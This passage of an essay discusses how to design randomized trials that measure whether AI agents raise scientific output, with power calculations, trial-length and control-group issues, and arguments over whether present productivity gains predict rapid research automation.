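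In laboratory fields, agents could help a great deal without making any experiment faster. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* gives the example of AlphaFold. Scientists had determined about 170,000 protein structures by experiment in 50 years, and AlphaFold has now predicted more than 200 million. The predictions did not change how laboratories make proteins, but they made it much easier to tell which proteins were worth making. Timing only the laboratory steps would miss this benefit, so studies should also count confirmed discoveries per experiment.

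### Designing a trial

No trial has yet measured all of this. A public funder that wanted to test whether agents increase the number of sound results scientists produce would first have to decide whether to randomly assign tasks, people or whole laboratories to use agents.

Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI yields the most information per person, but METR's programmers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Randomly assigning people avoids most of that problem, though METR expects that more people would refuse to take part and that the trial would be worse at detecting effects. Members of a laboratory also share code and data, so one person's agent can help a colleague in the control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises choosing the unit of assignment according to how far the tool's effects spread,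 which for most experimental science would mean assigning whole laboratories.

This reduces statistical precision, because people in the same laboratory tend to have similar output, so eight of them provide less information than eight unconnected scientists. If the intraclass correlation, which measures this similarity, is 0.1 (0 means none), the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1, or 1.7. A trial of 960 scientists would then be as informative as one of about 565 unconnected scientists.

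The trial should last at least two years, because many projects take that long, but the agents would change several times in that period. *AI RCTs Are Booming*, by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, examined trial registries, where researchers record their plans in advance. It found that planned trials of AI last 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models. At that rate, a two-year trial would span at least six generations.

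*Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version, so that everyone knows what the trial tested. That makes sense for a trial lasting a few weeks, but over two years the control group might be able to buy a better agent than the fixed one. The funder should give the treatment group the best agent on sale at any time, record every version and enrol a new batch of laboratories each year. The trial would then measure the effect of continuing access to good agents, which is what a university needs to know when deciding whether to pay for them.

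A study that tracks gains over time would need a way to separate the effect of better models from that of more experienced users. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such trials, and the solutions they document include standard libraries of tasks. Every six months, the study could randomly assign some participants an old or new agent for tasks from such a library. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends a similar cycle of a full evaluation, quick comparisons of versions, and another full evaluation once enough has changed.

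Graders should not know which group produced a paper. Even with names removed and the papers shuffled, AI-assisted prose may reveal the group, so graders should also guess which group produced each paper. If they guess much better than chance, their opinions of AI could have affected their ratings. At least two people should grade each paper, and an independent team should try to reproduce the results of a random sample of papers.

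The hardest problem is the control group, since no funder could forbid the scientists in it to use agents for two years. If agents spread among them as quickly as in Anthropic's trial, the two groups would soon work in much the same way. The researchers running the trial should therefore log how much everyone in both groups uses agents, so that nobody mistakes a small difference between the groups for a small effect of the tool.

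CGD suggests adding a third group that gets a version of the tool cheap enough to provide on a large scale. For research, this could be a cheap model with no user training or technical support. Many universities would probably offer their staff something closer to this than to the best agent with a tutorial.

### How large an effect a trial can detect

Anthropic's trial had groups of 400 and 560 people. Suppose each person submits one paper in six months on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events and has a variance equal to its average. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which measures how far it typically strays by luck, is:

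√(1/400 + 1/560) = 0.065 papers per person

By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false positive when there is none. Meeting that standard requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which in this trial means 18% more papers. If agents really raised output by 10%, the trial would miss the gain about two times in three. Any statistically significant gain it found would be an overestimate, because only estimates above about 13% would count as significant.

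Effects are harder to detect in real data than in this illustration because a few scientists submit far more papers than a Poisson distribution predicts, but adjusting for each person's past output makes them easier to detect. The trial's confidence interval, from 6.4% fewer papers to 14.5% more, suggests that the trial would usually have detected a gain of about 15%. It was too small to reliably detect smaller gains that would still be worth far more than the price of a subscription.

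The number of people needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller:

| True gain in papers | People per group in a six-month trial |
|---|---|
| 18% | About 480 |
| 10% | About 1,600 |
| 7.2% | About 3,000 |
| 3.5% | About 12,800 |

A longer trial needs fewer people because each one submits more papers. If output were on course to double in ten years, the average gain over the first two years would be about 7%. A two-year trial would need about 760 people in each group to detect that, or 1,300 if it assigned whole laboratories of eight people rather than individuals. That is expensive but possible, since OpenAI's programme for academic researchers attracted more than 13,000 applications. But if the control group's use of agents halved the difference, the trial would need four times as many people.

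*Principles and Guidelines* proposes a stricter standard for new claims about AI, with a false-alarm risk of 0.5% instead of 5%. Under that standard, the groups of 400 and 560 would usually show only gains above about 24%. The stricter standard is reasonable for a claim that agents work, but it makes a finding of "no significant effect" even weaker evidence that they don't work.

### Whether present gains predict future automation

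Some people think even well-run trials like these would tell us little about automation. In *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, Hanney expects trials to teach useful but very specific lessons about tools that are already out of date, and doubts that they can answer the big questions about AI. The investment blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The fastest Charles Jones scenario it discusses reaches 13%, and it attributes the gap largely to automation coming sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

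The best argument for this side comes from the bottleneck formula. Suppose agents do their share of research instantly, and that share grows from zero by ten percentage points a year. Output is twice its starting level after five years, five times after eight and ten times after nine. After ten years no human tasks remain, and only computing power and equipment limit the work. Someone who measured progress after three years would find output at 1.4 times its starting level and might reasonably conclude that agents were a useful but ordinary tool.

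Checking time could also fall suddenly. While people do every third step of a project, they have to check the agent's work before each of their steps. Once the agent can do every step, they may need to check only the final result.

Economists who calibrate their models on the past expect a slower change. Jones and Tonetti assume that every task is essential, so total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. According to a Princeton summary (2026), their model allows explosive growth, but these "weak links" delay it by 75 years. Merali extrapolates from the measured time savings and estimates that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade, or 1.8% a year. Doubling research output in ten years would require four times that rate.

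Iyer thinks that "research taste", the ability to choose good questions, will hold back automation, and cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR. They compare an agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. In March 2026, agents could find improvements to advanced algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. Cheap agents would then quickly exhaust the easy improvements and leave the hard ones to people. The model can be tested by checking whether each new generation of agents finds harder improvements.

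People who forecast a sudden jump in automation are inconsistent if they treat small present gains as irrelevant. If a trial had found that researchers using AI agents produced 30% more papers, many of them would have called it evidence for fast automation. A trial that finds no clear increase must then count against their forecast, at least slightly. If neither result could change their minds, their confidence must come from something else, and they should say what it is.

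How much a result should count depends on how differently the two forecasts would have predicted it. Suppose the fast forecast gave a 90% chance that Anthropic's trial would find no clear increase in papers, and the slow forecast gave 95%. After that result, a person who began with even odds on the two should give the fast one 49%. Now suppose the fast forecast gives an 80% chance that coverage will rise by at least ten percentage points in two years, and the slow one gives 30%. If coverage rises that much, a person who began with even odds should give the fast forecast 73%, and if it doesn't, 22%.

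Some forecasters who expect fast automation do adjust their dates in response to present gains. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. The August model by Lifland and colleagues starts from how much AI currently speeds up coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was that engineers work 2 times as fast with AI, with something like a lower bound of 1.04 times based on METR's second trial.

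That range strongly affects the forecast because the model extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is 1 at the median and 0.04 at the bound. Going from 0.04 to 1 takes 4.6 doublings, so if each doubling takes six months, starting at the bound delays the forecast date by more than two years. METR's confidence intervals also include no uplift, and if the value starts at zero, the model never reaches automation. A precise measurement of present uplift would therefore be very useful even to people who expect a jump.

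The two sides could agree to track coverage, the share of long tasks that agents finish without help. People who expect a jump should predict how coverage will grow and name a date by which a lack of growth would count against them. People who expect slow change should say how much coverage would have to rise in two years to change their minds. At present, the growth in coverage from one generation of agents to the next is the most informative thing to measure, much more so than a single trial's average.

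Few of the many trials now coming will answer this question. CGD counted about 900 trials registered in the first half of 2026 in two registries used by economists, and about one in five involves AI. More than half of the AI trials concern behaviour, education or labour. Anthropic has committed $200 million to large trials and pilots, though not all of them will study AI. The newsletter Import AI reports that researchers at GovAI and Oxford have proposed 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, which companies could publish regularly.

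Official statistics on research and development could help too, although they mainly cover spending and staff. If the number of researchers grew by 4% a year, sound results would have to grow by about 11.5% a year for output per researcher to double in ten years. Such a rise in national figures wouldn't show that agents caused it, but if the figures showed no such rise, anyone forecasting rapid automation would have to explain why.
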